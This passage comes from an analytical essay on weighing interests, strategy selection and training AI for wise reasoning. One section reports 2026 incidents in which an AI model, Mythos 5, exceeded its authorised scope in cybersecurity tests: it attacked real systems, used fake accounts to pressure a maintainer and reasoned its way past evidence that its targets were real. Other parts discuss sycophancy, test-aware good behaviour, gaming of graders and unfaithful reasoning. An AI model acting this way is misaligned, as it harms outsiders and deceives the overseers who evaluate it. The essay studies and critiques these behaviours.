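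The third friend has the hardest case to make, because letting the rooms is better than selling for both siblings. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to strict equality. He might answer that an unequal result would sour their relationship, but if the siblings considered this when they rated the plans, he is counting it twice. He would then have to say that equality matters even when it benefits nobody, which some people believe.

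It is harder to choose between the other two friends. Suppose the brother gave up his job for three years to nurse their mother, and one of the friends thinks that his interests should count for more. If each of his points counts k times as much as one of hers, keeping the house is worth 10 + 2k and letting the rooms is worth 6 + 5k. The second is larger when

k > 4/3.

So a friend who wants the largest total will change her answer if she thinks the brother's interests should count over a third more than his sister's. Even if she knew everything about those three years, she would still have to decide whether they justify the extra weight.

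Even counting the siblings equally is difficult, because they may use the scale differently. The brother may be reserved, so that his 5 means as much happiness as his sister's 10. If the friends double his ratings to allow for this, the totals become 14, 16 and 12, and letting the rooms has the highest total. The friends could study how the siblings talk and behave, but they would still have to decide how to compare one person's happiness with another's.

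The mathematician John Nash proposed a method that avoids this comparison by multiplying the two sides' gains. If both siblings would get nothing without an agreement, the products are 20, 30 and 16, so they should let the rooms. Doubling the brother's ratings doubles all three products and leaves their order unchanged. But the method measures gains from what each person would have without an agreement. If the sister lives in the house and can stay there, having no agreement might be worth 5 to her and only 1 to her brother. Keeping the house would then score 5 × 1 = 5, and letting the rooms 1 × 4 = 4. Selling would leave her worse off than no agreement, so she would refuse. The method now favours the sister because she has the stronger bargaining position, and the friends have to decide whether that should matter.

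Experience will correct some of the friends' mistakes. After a year of slow payments, the brother may say that the plan was a 3 for him, not a 2, and the friends can change that number in the table. But he cannot report in the same way that they gave his interests too little weight. That would be his opinion, and his sister could disagree.

People get some feedback on how they balance interests, because those who feel cheated stop cooperating. Johnson and colleagues suggest that when people deal with the same partners repeatedly, or care about their reputations, serving the common good may be the most effective policy even for a selfish person. A shopkeeper who overcharges his regular customers, for example, will lose them. Such feedback could teach very different people to consider others' interests, but only the interests of those who can retaliate. The brother can refuse to sign the papers,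 but an elderly aunt who rents a room in the house and has nowhere else to go has no such power, so the siblings could ignore her interests without suffering for it.

### When a compromise is the wrong answer

Recognizing conflicting interests is one part of balancing viewpoints, and a rater could score it fairly neutrally by checking whether the writer noticed what each sibling stood to gain or lose. But to score how well the writer integrated those interests, the rater has to decide what counts as a good result. If the rater gives credit for balance or for seeking compromise, as the wise-reasoning measures do, an essay recommending that the sister keep the house will probably score lower than one recommending that the siblings rent out the rooms. The friend who wants the largest total would then seem less wise than the friend who wants to protect the worse-off sibling, simply because they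 have different values.

Some compromises are bad for everyone involved. In the job negotiation that Galinsky and colleagues studied, the bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter, and these values were reversed for holiday time. If points rise evenly, splitting both issues in half gives each side 2,000 + 800 = 2,800 points. If the candidate gets the whole bonus and the recruiter gets her preferred holiday terms, each side receives 4,000. Two people who cared only about being fair and reasonable might split both issues and end up with 1,200 fewer points each.

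Compromise is unfair when one side has no legitimate claim, even if trading one issue for another counts as a kind of compromise. Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's £900 deposit although she left the flat in perfect condition, and then offers to give back half. If she accepted, she would lose £450 because he made a false claim. He would also learn that false claims pay, and his next tenant might suffer for it. The tenant may reasonably decide that £450 is not worth a year of letters and court forms, but that gives her no reason to think the landlord's wishes deserved half the weight.

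A person can look for a compromise without accepting one, and looking usually has little downside. In doing so, the tenant might find out that the landlord had confused her flat with another. A rater could therefore give credit for considering a compromise and not deduct any when a writer rejects it for good reasons. But the rater would have to judge whether the reasons were good, which in this case means judging who is entitled to the money.

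She could keep more of her own values out of the score by asking the writer to state a rule for weighing the interests and then checking whether he applied it correctly. He could get full marks whether his rule favored the largest total benefit or protected the worse-off sibling. But he could also get full marks for a rule that openly gave the brother's interests no weight. Few people would call that balancing, so even a minimal version of the skill seems to need some rule about whose interests count.

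### Chatbots that hear one side

Users can choose a confidence threshold, but letting them choose how to balance viewpoints is much less attractive, because the user is often one of the people in the dispute. If the sister asks a chatbot whether her brother is being unreasonable about the house, she shouldn't be the only one to decide how much his interests count.

Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval of their answers, which can lead to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had relied too heavily on short-term user feedback.

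Approval could have this effect in a family quarrel. Suppose users approve of 80 per cent of answers that take their side and 50 per cent of answers that tell them they are partly wrong. A model that always takes the user's side will get more reward than one that tries to be fair, whatever the facts of each quarrel. The advice may harm the brother, but he never rates it. In terms of the earlier calculation, his k is zero, so the plan that gives his sister 10 points wins.

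It is also hard for the chatbot to understand the brother, because it has only his sister's description of him and can't ask him anything. It could imagine his point of view, but the experiments with couples give little reason to trust that method, at least in people. It would often do better to tell the sister what it would need to know from him, or suggest that she ask him herself.

Better feedback from the sister would help somewhat. If developers asked her for a rating six months later, she might regret advice that pleased her at the time but ended her relationship with her brother. But her rating would reflect his interests only to the extent that she had come to care about them or had suffered from ignoring them.

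Developers could instead use raters who have no stake in the quarrel. These raters would be less likely to favour the sister, but they would bring their own views about how to weigh interests. Another problem, Johnson and colleagues note, is that training usually rewards a model's output and not its reasoning, so an answer may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. If the raters like compromise, a model can learn to recommend one in every dispute without considering anybody's interests. Such a model might tell the tenant to let her landlord keep £450. A model trained on tenants' approval might encourage her to demand the full £900 even if she had left a hole in the wall.

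## Fitting the strategy to the situation

If a chatbot recommends a compromise in every dispute, its advice might suit the siblings who inherited the house, but it would cost the tenant £450. To treat the two disputes differently, a reasoner has to notice that both siblings have a legitimate claim, while the landlord has none. Johnson and colleagues call this skill context adaptability and consider it crucial for settling conflicts between object-level strategies.

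Psychologists studied how people choose among strategies long before anyone proposed wise machines. In one formal account, people learn from experience which strategies work best. In another, borrowed from computer science, people weigh the benefit of further thought against the time and effort it requires.

### Learning which strategy pays

Rieskamp and Otto (2006) proposed in their theory of strategy selection learning (SSL) that people have a repertoire of strategies and an expectation of how well each one will do. People use a strategy more often the better they expect it to do, and they update that expectation when they see the result.

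Suppose an estate agent wants to predict which of two houses will sell first. She can look only at the asking price, or weigh the price, condition, garden and local school. In a simple version of the theory, she starts with an expectation of 10 for each method, so she uses each half the time. Every correct prediction adds 1 to the expectation for the method she used. Once correct predictions have added 20 for price alone and 5 for the fuller method, the expectations are 30 and 15, so she will look only at the price two times in three.

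Rieskamp and Otto tested the theory in four experiments. Feedback substantially improved people's inferences, and after enough practice, the best strategy in their repertoire was the one that best predicted their answers. *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) describes an experiment in which people chose repeatedly between investments. They learned within minutes to ignore the other attributes when a single one determined which investment was better, and they learned to combine several when no single one did.

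This is good evidence for convergence. A charity's treasurer and a money launderer would learn the same lesson from the same investments, because the same mistakes would cost them both money.

However, the theory explains only how people find the strategy that works best on average. Under this theory, an estate agent who has learned that price decides most sales would also look only at price when valuing a lighthouse. Lieder and Griffiths therefore proposed that people learn to use the features of each problem to predict how accurate each strategy will be and how long it will take, and then choose the one with the best predicted trade-off. In one of their experiments, people learned from limited experience which sorting method would work best for each problem. The older theories could not explain this result.

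An earlier paper, *When to use which heuristic*, draws the same distinction. Learning from rewards can explain how people adapt when all their problems are of one type, but the newer account also explains how they adapt to a mixture of types. Adapting to a mixture is much closer to context adaptability, because it depends on noticing how problems differ.

### What another hour of thought is worth

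Lieder and Griffiths built their model on rational metareasoning, a theory that the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published in 1991. Its central quantity, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates, is the value of a computation, meaning a piece of further thinking. In simplified form, it is

value of thinking = expected worth of the best action after thinking − worth of the best action now − cost of thinking.

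A rational agent does the thinking with the highest value, and it stops and acts when no further thinking has positive value. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this rule to training language models.

Suppose Daphne, the cardiologist, must choose between two treatments. Seven in ten patients with these symptoms have a condition that only the first treatment cures, and the other three have one that only the second cures. If she acts now, she should choose the first treatment, which has a 0.70 chance of success. Her junior colleague correctly identifies a patient's condition 80 per cent of the time. If she asks him and follows his advice, her chance of success rises to 0.80. If a cure counts as 1 and a failure as 0, asking him is worth 0.10, before subtracting any drawbacks of asking.

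The whole gain comes from cases where his answer changes her decision. If he were right only 65 per cent of the time, she should choose the first treatment whatever he said, so asking him would not help. His opinion would still be evidence, but too weak to outweigh how common the first condition is.

Asking him also means keeping the patient in hospital for another night. One patient hardly minds and subtracts 0.02 for the delay. Asking is then worth 0.80 − 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.08, so Daphne should ask. Another patient would miss his daughter's wedding and subtracts 0.15. For him, asking is worth −0.05, so she should treat him immediately.

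Daphne reasons equally well in both cases. She takes the patients' goals as inputs, and her procedure would work just as well with any other goals. A burglar could use it to decide whether to watch a house for one more night. So this kind of strategy selection seems value-neutral both in definition and in use.

This is harder for an outsider to score neutrally. An examiner who saw only that one patient got a second opinion and the other didn't might mark Daphne down for inconsistency. As with confidence thresholds, the examiner would have to know what the people involved wanted.

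The formula also doesn't specify whose burdens to count. If Daphne counted only her own time, a patient's night in hospital would take almost none of it, so she would keep both patients in. She would be treating the second patient badly even though she had applied the procedure correctly.

Nobody can do this calculation for every decision. Lieder and Griffiths point out that a full analysis of costs and benefits would usually take longer than using the most accurate strategy. The analysis could also go on forever, since a person would have to decide how long to spend deciding how long to think. People can avoid this analysis by using learned predictions, because they can quickly recognise a familiar type of problem. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) explains, in a discussion of planning, that the value of one step may also depend on what follows it. For example, fetching a patient's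 old records is useless unless somebody reads them.

People seem to learn an approximation by trial and error, but not all learn it well. In an experiment reported in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022), some participants learned to adjust how much they planned according to the costs and benefits of planning, while others struggled. Researchers also disagree about how people learn planning strategies, and *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* (2023) describes earlier findings as inconsistent and even contradictory.

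### Kind and wicked environments

The estate agent learns because she soon finds out which house sold first. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments like hers "kind" because feedback is prompt, plentiful and accurate. He called environments "wicked" when feedback is late, missing or misleading.

One of Hogarth's examples is a physician in the early twentieth century who had a reputation for recognising typhoid before patients showed clear symptoms. He diagnosed patients by feeling their tongues, and went from bed to bed without washing his hands. Many of the patients he picked out did develop typhoid, so experience seemed to confirm his skill, but he was infecting them himself.

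This case matters for the argument about convergence because the physician got plenty of feedback, and any colleague who copied his method would have become just as confident in it. Agreement among experienced people is therefore weak evidence of skill unless they learned in a kind environment, since people in a wicked one can all learn the same mistake.

In a 2009 paper, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when experience produces trustworthy intuitions. Kahneman was known for his research on errors of judgment, while Klein had studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions in seconds. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues. Firefighters can meet both conditions because fires behave in fairly regular ways and the results of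 their decisions are soon visible. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters get plenty of practice, but the cues they rely on predict very little.

Kahneman and Klein also warned that people can be very confident in an intuition even when neither condition holds. The same professional may have good intuitions about one task and poor ones about another. Daphne might know when to trust her first impression of a heart rhythm, since a test will soon show whether she was right. She could be much worse at judging which patients will still be taking their tablets in ten years, because most of them will be seeing another doctor by then.

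### Decisions that come only once

Some of the decisions for which people most want wisdom come once in a lifetime. Suppose a 58-year-old man is considering quitting his job to care for his wife, who has dementia. Kahneman and Klein's first condition partly holds, because doctors can tell him roughly how the disease progresses and an accountant can tell him what he would lose. But he has never made this decision before, and he will never see how the alternative would have turned out. A few years of caring for her may also change what he thinks matters.

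Learning from rewards can't help him much, because he has no record of which strategies work for this problem. Lieder and Griffiths' account helps a little more, because he can look for features this decision shares with earlier ones. Perhaps he once turned down a promotion so that his children could stay at their school, and was glad he did. But he would need the sort of experience he lacks to know whether that resemblance matters.

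Learning a good strategy also requires experimentation. Lieder and Griffiths describe a trade-off between using the strategy that has worked best so far and trying others that might be better. The estate agent can accept a few bad predictions if she learns from them, because she will value hundreds more houses. The husband won't face another decision of this kind, so he can't apply what he learns from his mistakes.

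*Cultivating wisdom through metacognition* recommends metacognition for decisions like this one. But if people learn from feedback how to choose among strategies, using metacognition does not give them better feedback. If Johnson and colleagues are right that metacognition is largely an evolved ability, the brain could have built into it some of the experience of the countless people who faced similar decisions, even if each faced them only once. But natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which may not help the husband decide how he and his wife should live.

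He can still learn more before deciding. The leader of a carers' group may have watched fifty families make similar decisions, and can tell him how exhausted people become and what they wish they had arranged sooner. Her environment is only partly kind, because she hears less from families who stopped coming. He could also take a month's unpaid leave before resigning. By the formula, the month is worthwhile if the benefit of possibly changing his mind exceeds its cost. It would teach him about the daily work, but not how he will feel in five years.

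The evidence therefore supports the idea that people come to select strategies in similar ways when problems recur and results are clear. But the experiments used tasks such as investments, sorting and mental arithmetic, so they give little reason to expect that people with different histories will come to handle a decision like the husband's in the same way.

### AI models that misjudged their situation

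Two inquiries in 2026 examined AI models that kept using a strategy in a situation where it was wrong. Both concerned cybersecurity exercises, in which testers ask a model to break into a mock computer network and retrieve hidden data. Such an attack is harmless in a mock network but can be a crime on the real internet.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, covers four incidents in which testers told its Claude models that they had no internet access, when a setup mistake had given them access. In the most serious incident, a model called Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that check new uploads.

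The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. To test whether it could recognise the evidence against this, Anthropic showed the results of its actions one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be from real systems. During the exercise, the model had clearly identified such evidence in the results of only 1 per cent of its actions.

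This comparison is not entirely fair, because the copies saw each result without the earlier context. Someone with good reason to believe an exercise is simulated can reasonably discount a few signs that it isn't. But the signs kept accumulating, and the model tended to treat them as proof of how elaborate the simulation was.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the exercise with stronger evidence. At one important point, this led the model to write that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when the results included an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet. Even then, in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

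The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, investigated a separate incident from July. AISI (2026) reported in October that Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Its *Incident Report* explains that the conditions were unusually permissive because the testers had allowed internet access and disabled some safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model did things the testers had not authorized in nine of 43 runs.

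In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools, so nobody was at risk. They edited the summary from which the model resumed its work, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With about four of these, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays.

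Other models behaved similarly, though usually less often. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

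### A missing skill, or a skill that did not govern conduct

Whether Mythos 5 lacked context adaptability depends partly on how the skill is defined. If it means noticing the features of a situation and changing strategy accordingly, the model clearly failed. A driver who can describe black ice in a classroom but doesn't slow down for it on the road lacks part of the skill of driving. If the skill is only recognising the features, the model had much of it, since it could usually recognise them when asked.

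Mythos 5's bad arguments do not seem to come simply from poor reasoning ability. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did. All the invalid arguments they identified also supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary incompetence should produce some mistakes in the other direction. One argument, for example, was that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in question.

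They call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusions help them complete a task. Their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they had little information about the training. Anthropic, which had access to that information, found no single root cause. It found biased reasoning in some training runs, but this did not become more frequent as training went on.

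Part of the problem may have been that the model lost track of the relevant facts. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model immediately stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier. The students in the experiments on Solomon's paradox likewise seemed to know how to reason wisely about a betrayal, but often didn't until prompted by an instruction about pronouns.

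The value-of-thinking formula suggests another explanation. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a target is real, finishing the task is worth 1, harming a real person is worth −5, and a conclusive check subtracts 0.05. Going ahead without checking is worth 1 − (0.1 × 5) = 0.5. Checking first, and stopping if the target is real, is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, so an agent with these values should check. An agent that gives no weight to strangers would go ahead whatever it found, so checking would only lose it 0.05.

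Anthropic found that once Mythos 5 had reached the internet, it never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. Several times, it noted that its next step would work either way. Under the formula, an agent that cares only about its task should skip the test in that case, so the model may have chosen its strategy competently, given very narrow ends. The evidence doesn't settle this, because a careless agent would also skip the test, and the model made those remarks about practical steps, not harmful ones.

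The other Claude models in Anthropic's inquiry failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so better information would probably have prevented much of the harm. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real but misread the results. It behaved very differently when Anthropic gave it an approved way to end a broken exercise, which it used in every replay within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone down.

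Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Newer models did not always do better. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the three. Astra's figure is hard to interpret, because in most runs it wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. At Anthropic, the rate fell from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would be skilled at fitting its strategy to the situation without being better aligned.

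## Training machines to reason wisely when no outcome can score them

Ordinary training rewards what a model produces, not how it got there, so it can't easily correct a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Developers choose a loss function, a formula that measures how bad each output is, and adjust the model to lower that measure. Johnson and colleagues give this focus on outputs as one reason why experience alone is unlikely to teach machines metacognition. They write that a model might often copy a wise person's decisions, but "it would not itself be metacognitively wise".

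Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether she should report a friend who came to work smelling of alcohol. One model takes into account that she has described a single shift and that an illness could also explain the smell, so it replies that it may be missing something and asks whether this has happened before. A second model gives the same reply only because it has learned that judges like advice with a sentence like that. Both get the same reward. Later, the second model gives the same reply to a nurse who has found her friend drunk on six shifts.

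### Two training recipes

Johnson and colleagues suggest two ways to change how models are trained. Developers could first train a model to recognise when a strategy is appropriate, such as when to be humble, and then train it to carry out the strategy. Or they could ask the model for both its metacognitive strategy and its answer, and reward it only if the combination is right.

To train recognition, a developer could collect thousands of dilemmas and label the ones that call for humility. The labels have to mark needless humility as a mistake. Suppose humility is appropriate in 30 per cent of cases. A judge gives one point for a humble answer in those cases and takes off d points for a humble answer in any other. A model that is always humble averages

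0.3 − 0.7d

points, while a model that is humble only when it should be averages 0.3. If the judge doesn't mind needless humility, d is zero and the two models score the same. Even a small penalty would separate them, but then somebody has to decide when humility is needless. In the nurse's case, that depends on how bad it would be to accuse an innocent friend and how bad it would be to leave a drunk colleague in charge of patients.

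Rewarding the combination addresses a different problem, that of lucky answers. A model that gave the nurse good advice but named an unsuitable strategy would get no reward. But a model could settle on its advice first and learn to report whichever strategy judges expect to see with it. The reward would then detect a mismatch between the advice and the reported strategy, but not between those statements and the model's reasoning.

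Training still needs a source of reward. Johnson and colleagues propose comparing the model with what a wise human would do, or judging whether its explanations are acceptable. Both standards rest on people's opinions. Psychologists have no independent test of who is wise, so two companies that picked different wise people would train different models, and later outcomes would not necessarily make those models more alike.

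Researchers have tried something similar to the recognition recipe on problems with known answers. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes a method in which a model sees a problem, the right answer and two attempts at reasoning. It learns to write a short comparison and pick the more reliable attempt. Reinforcement learning follows this training, and the model no longer sees the right answer when it solves problems by itself.

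*MIRAGE* (2026) separates choosing a perspective from using it. A small model selects from 20 ways of looking at a question, and a larger model reasons from each one selected. The researchers trained only the small model, using 5,700 multiple-choice exam questions. It learned to select about eight perspectives on average and to rely heavily on a few of them.

So developers can train the selection of a strategy separately from its execution. But both methods used questions with an answer key. Without one, someone would have to judge which of two lines of reasoning about the nurse's friend was more reliable. Some of the design changes that Johnson and colleagues list as more speculative also need an answer key. For example, a system could keep a reliability score for each source and lower it when the source's information led to errors. That would work well for train times but badly for advice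 on loyalty to friends, where the system has no record of its errors.

### Machines on tests made for people

Johnson and colleagues would start with the tasks psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. A model would read a new, detailed social dilemma and reflect on what to do next. Human raters, such as experts, would then score its reflections on criteria fixed in advance. Other models could do the scoring if their scores agreed with the raters'. Johnson and colleagues also want to include problems that AI agents may face themselves, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

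As with people, a high score might only show that a model has learned which themes to mention. Language models already do well when ordinary readers judge their advice. The University of Melbourne's *Move over, agony aunt* describes how Howe and colleagues compared ChatGPT's replies to 50 dilemmas from ten advice columns with the columnists' own. In two surveys of about 400 people each, most participants found ChatGPT's advice more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gives better advice* adds that 77 per cent still wanted a human to answer their own questions about social conflicts, although they could not reliably tell which replies a human had written.

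In a later experiment, Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 online evaluators to compare advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes an ethics column. Scientific American reports that the evaluators rated the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. But they were judging how the advice read, without having to follow it or hearing from anyone who had.

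Human ratings are also noisy. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), raters scored images, outreach messages and humorous acronyms without knowing which model had helped to produce each one. The average correlation between two raters was .387 for images, .280 for messages and .226 for acronyms. By the Spearman-Brown formula, which also applies to averaging over conflicts, about eight raters would be needed to reach a reliability of .70 on the acronyms. Averaging reduces the effect of raters' individual quirks, but it does not weaken any bias they all share, such as a preference for advice that sounds modest.

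AI judges are cheaper than human ones, but the evidence on their reliability conflicts. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) cites earlier research in which strong models agreed with human experts on more than 80 per cent of paired comparisons, about as often as humans agree with each other. Its researchers still checked several candidate judges against 405 labels from three psychologists before choosing one.

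In medicine, models did much worse. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had specialists and frontier models compare the same pairs of answers to questions from clinical practice. It measured their agreement by Kendall's tau, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers and averaged −0.200. A panel of models averaged −0.067, so using several AI judges did not produce agreement with the specialists either.

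High agreement can also mislead, because a judge's ratings can correlate perfectly with accurate ones even if every rating is two points too high. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* describes a milder version of this problem. ChatGPT's ratings of 60 situations seemed close to people's but differed meaningfully in 52 of them. One version of the model used only nine different scores, while the human ratings included 57. A judge that gives so many situations the same score is poorly suited to rewarding context adaptability, which depends on noticing how cases differ.

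### Asking a model whether it could be wrong

An easier approach is to leave the model as it is and ask it to reconsider. Thomas Hills, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, took the idea from research on human decisions, where people often judge better after considering why they might be mistaken. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o that question after it had answered three kinds of prompt.

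In one prompt, the model had to assign each of 14 words to Sara or John. It gave the family words, such as "home" and "children", to Sara and the work words, such as "salary" and "career", to John. When Hills asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes. In another, it answered an exam question about a disease of the Glianorex, an organ that other researchers had invented to test whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. After the follow-up question, it said that the disease appeared to be fictional. The last prompt was about the claim that too much choice makes people less satisfied. The model's first answer left out the evidence against this, including an analysis of 50 experiments in which the average effect was close to zero. It mentioned the controversy after Hills asked the follow-up question.

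Hills got consistent results from more than ten runs of each case, and similar results from three other models. The demonstrations suggest that models have relevant knowledge they don't use until someone asks for it, much as students reasoned better about a betrayal after changing a pronoun.

They don't show that the question makes answers more accurate, because all three first answers were flawed. A model that said "Yes, I could be wrong" to everybody would have looked just as good. A fair test would also put the question to models that had answered correctly and count how many abandoned a right answer. Yang, Zhan and colleagues, in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Model*, found a similar failure in an older model, Llama2-7B-Chat. It identified biased content well but also classified more than 90 per cent of unbiased content as biased.

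Hills also recommends asking the question repeatedly. In a moral dilemma, this eventually led ChatGPT to mention many biases, including omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm through inaction to harm through action. But a long enough list of possible faults will usually include the real one, and the user still has to work out which it is.

Other research suggests that better prompts have a limited effect. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports a test of 45 models on 220 scenarios written by psychologists, with more than 2.8 million responses. Models showed the eight cognitive biases studied in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of situations. More specific prompts reduced bias by up to 14.9 per cent, while larger models reduced it by up to 39.5 per cent.

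*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which asking models to reflect improved their reasoning, and others in which models reflected badly and reinforced their errors. The review found no agreed definition of metacognition in language models. Researchers often use the word for any second look at an answer, which may partly explain why they disagree about whether models have it.

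### Humility for show

Chris Leong, who is mainly interested in AI advisers that work alongside people, worries that models could easily learn to "Goodhart" the proposal's tests, that is, to raise their scores without acquiring what the tests are supposed to measure. They would apply metacognition just deeply enough to satisfy human raters.

Reading a model's reasoning as well as its answer may not catch this, because the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into test questions. When models used a hint, the rate at which their reasoning mentioned it was often below 20 per cent. Training on correct answers at first made the reasoning a more accurate account of how models reached their answers, but the improvement levelled off. A model could therefore write thoughtfully about the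 limits of its knowledge but choose its advice for some other reason.

Johnson and colleagues accept that models make up explanations, and point out that people may do so too. One of them, Nick Chater, has argued that the human mind is "flat", with no hidden reasons for introspection to find. If so, a person's account of her own thinking is always a story she constructs afterwards. It can still be useful, because a person who has given a reason is under some pressure to act on it later. If the same were true of machines, a model that told the nurse it needed more facts would be more likely to look for them. Mythos 5 is a discouraging example, because when asked, it often said that an attack would harm a real person and still continued the attack.

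Models may also think about the judge instead of the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about new AI models, says he thinks a later version is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is his overall impression, not an experimental result.

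Tests of what a model does are harder to pass just by using the right phrases. Liu and colleagues describe one definition of "meta-reflection" under which a model must change strategy when a change in the task's constraints would make its old strategy start to fail. This works when researchers can measure performance. In the nurse's case, testers could instead vary the facts and see whether the advice changes when she has seen her friend drunk on six shifts, or when her friend works in the laundry rather than in intensive care. Testers would only have to agree on which facts should change the advice, which is easier than agreeing on the best advice, though people will sometimes still disagree.

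Leong also suspects that people sometimes know what to do without being able to explain it. If so, a model that learned from explanations would miss part of what wise people know. Grossmann replied that in most of the cultures he has evidence on, people think a wise decision relies mainly on deliberation. But this is evidence of what people admire, and an experienced ward manager may still spot a colleague in trouble long before she can explain how she knows.

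Johnson and colleagues call benchmarks a crucial start but write that "there is no substitute for interacting with the real world", and conclude that society should integrate these systems slowly. They expect both users and other stakeholders to judge how wise a system is. Including other stakeholders is better than asking users alone, since the nurse's friend might see the chatbot's advice very differently. Real use would also expose some kinds of bad advice. If the chatbot wrongly told the nurse that her report would be anonymous, she would soon find out, but she might never learn whether she had been too loyal to her friend or not loyal enough.

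### Proofs and research proposals

Mathematics is the clearest case of what AI can do when a computer can check the result. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems.

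Judgments of research proposals are much harder to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each group of three proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and on which a researcher was strongly confident.

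This left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with the preferred answers an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the other 18 models scored within the range expected from guessing. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

Fable 5's score may be partly due to luck. With 92 pairs, a guessing model's score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the best of 19 guessing models would score almost 60 per cent on average. But Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when Baig and colleagues let it think for longer, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

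The shortfall seems to extend beyond this small test. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares models' ratings of research ideas with 25,139 expert ratings. No model's ratings correlated with the experts' above .35 on any dimension. The experts scored weak ideas harshly, while the models rated almost everything acceptable.

Several factors besides a lack of judgment could explain the gap, and some of them probably contribute to it, so the gap alone doesn't show that models can reason but lack judgment.

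One is haste. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the procedure supports this figure. The reader also pointed out that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and could not search the web. Either the researchers or Fable 5 might need much longer to form a considered opinion.

Some of the models' errors look easier to fix than poor judgment. Swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question. The models may have focused on the question because developers train them to follow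 users' requests, which is useful in other tasks.

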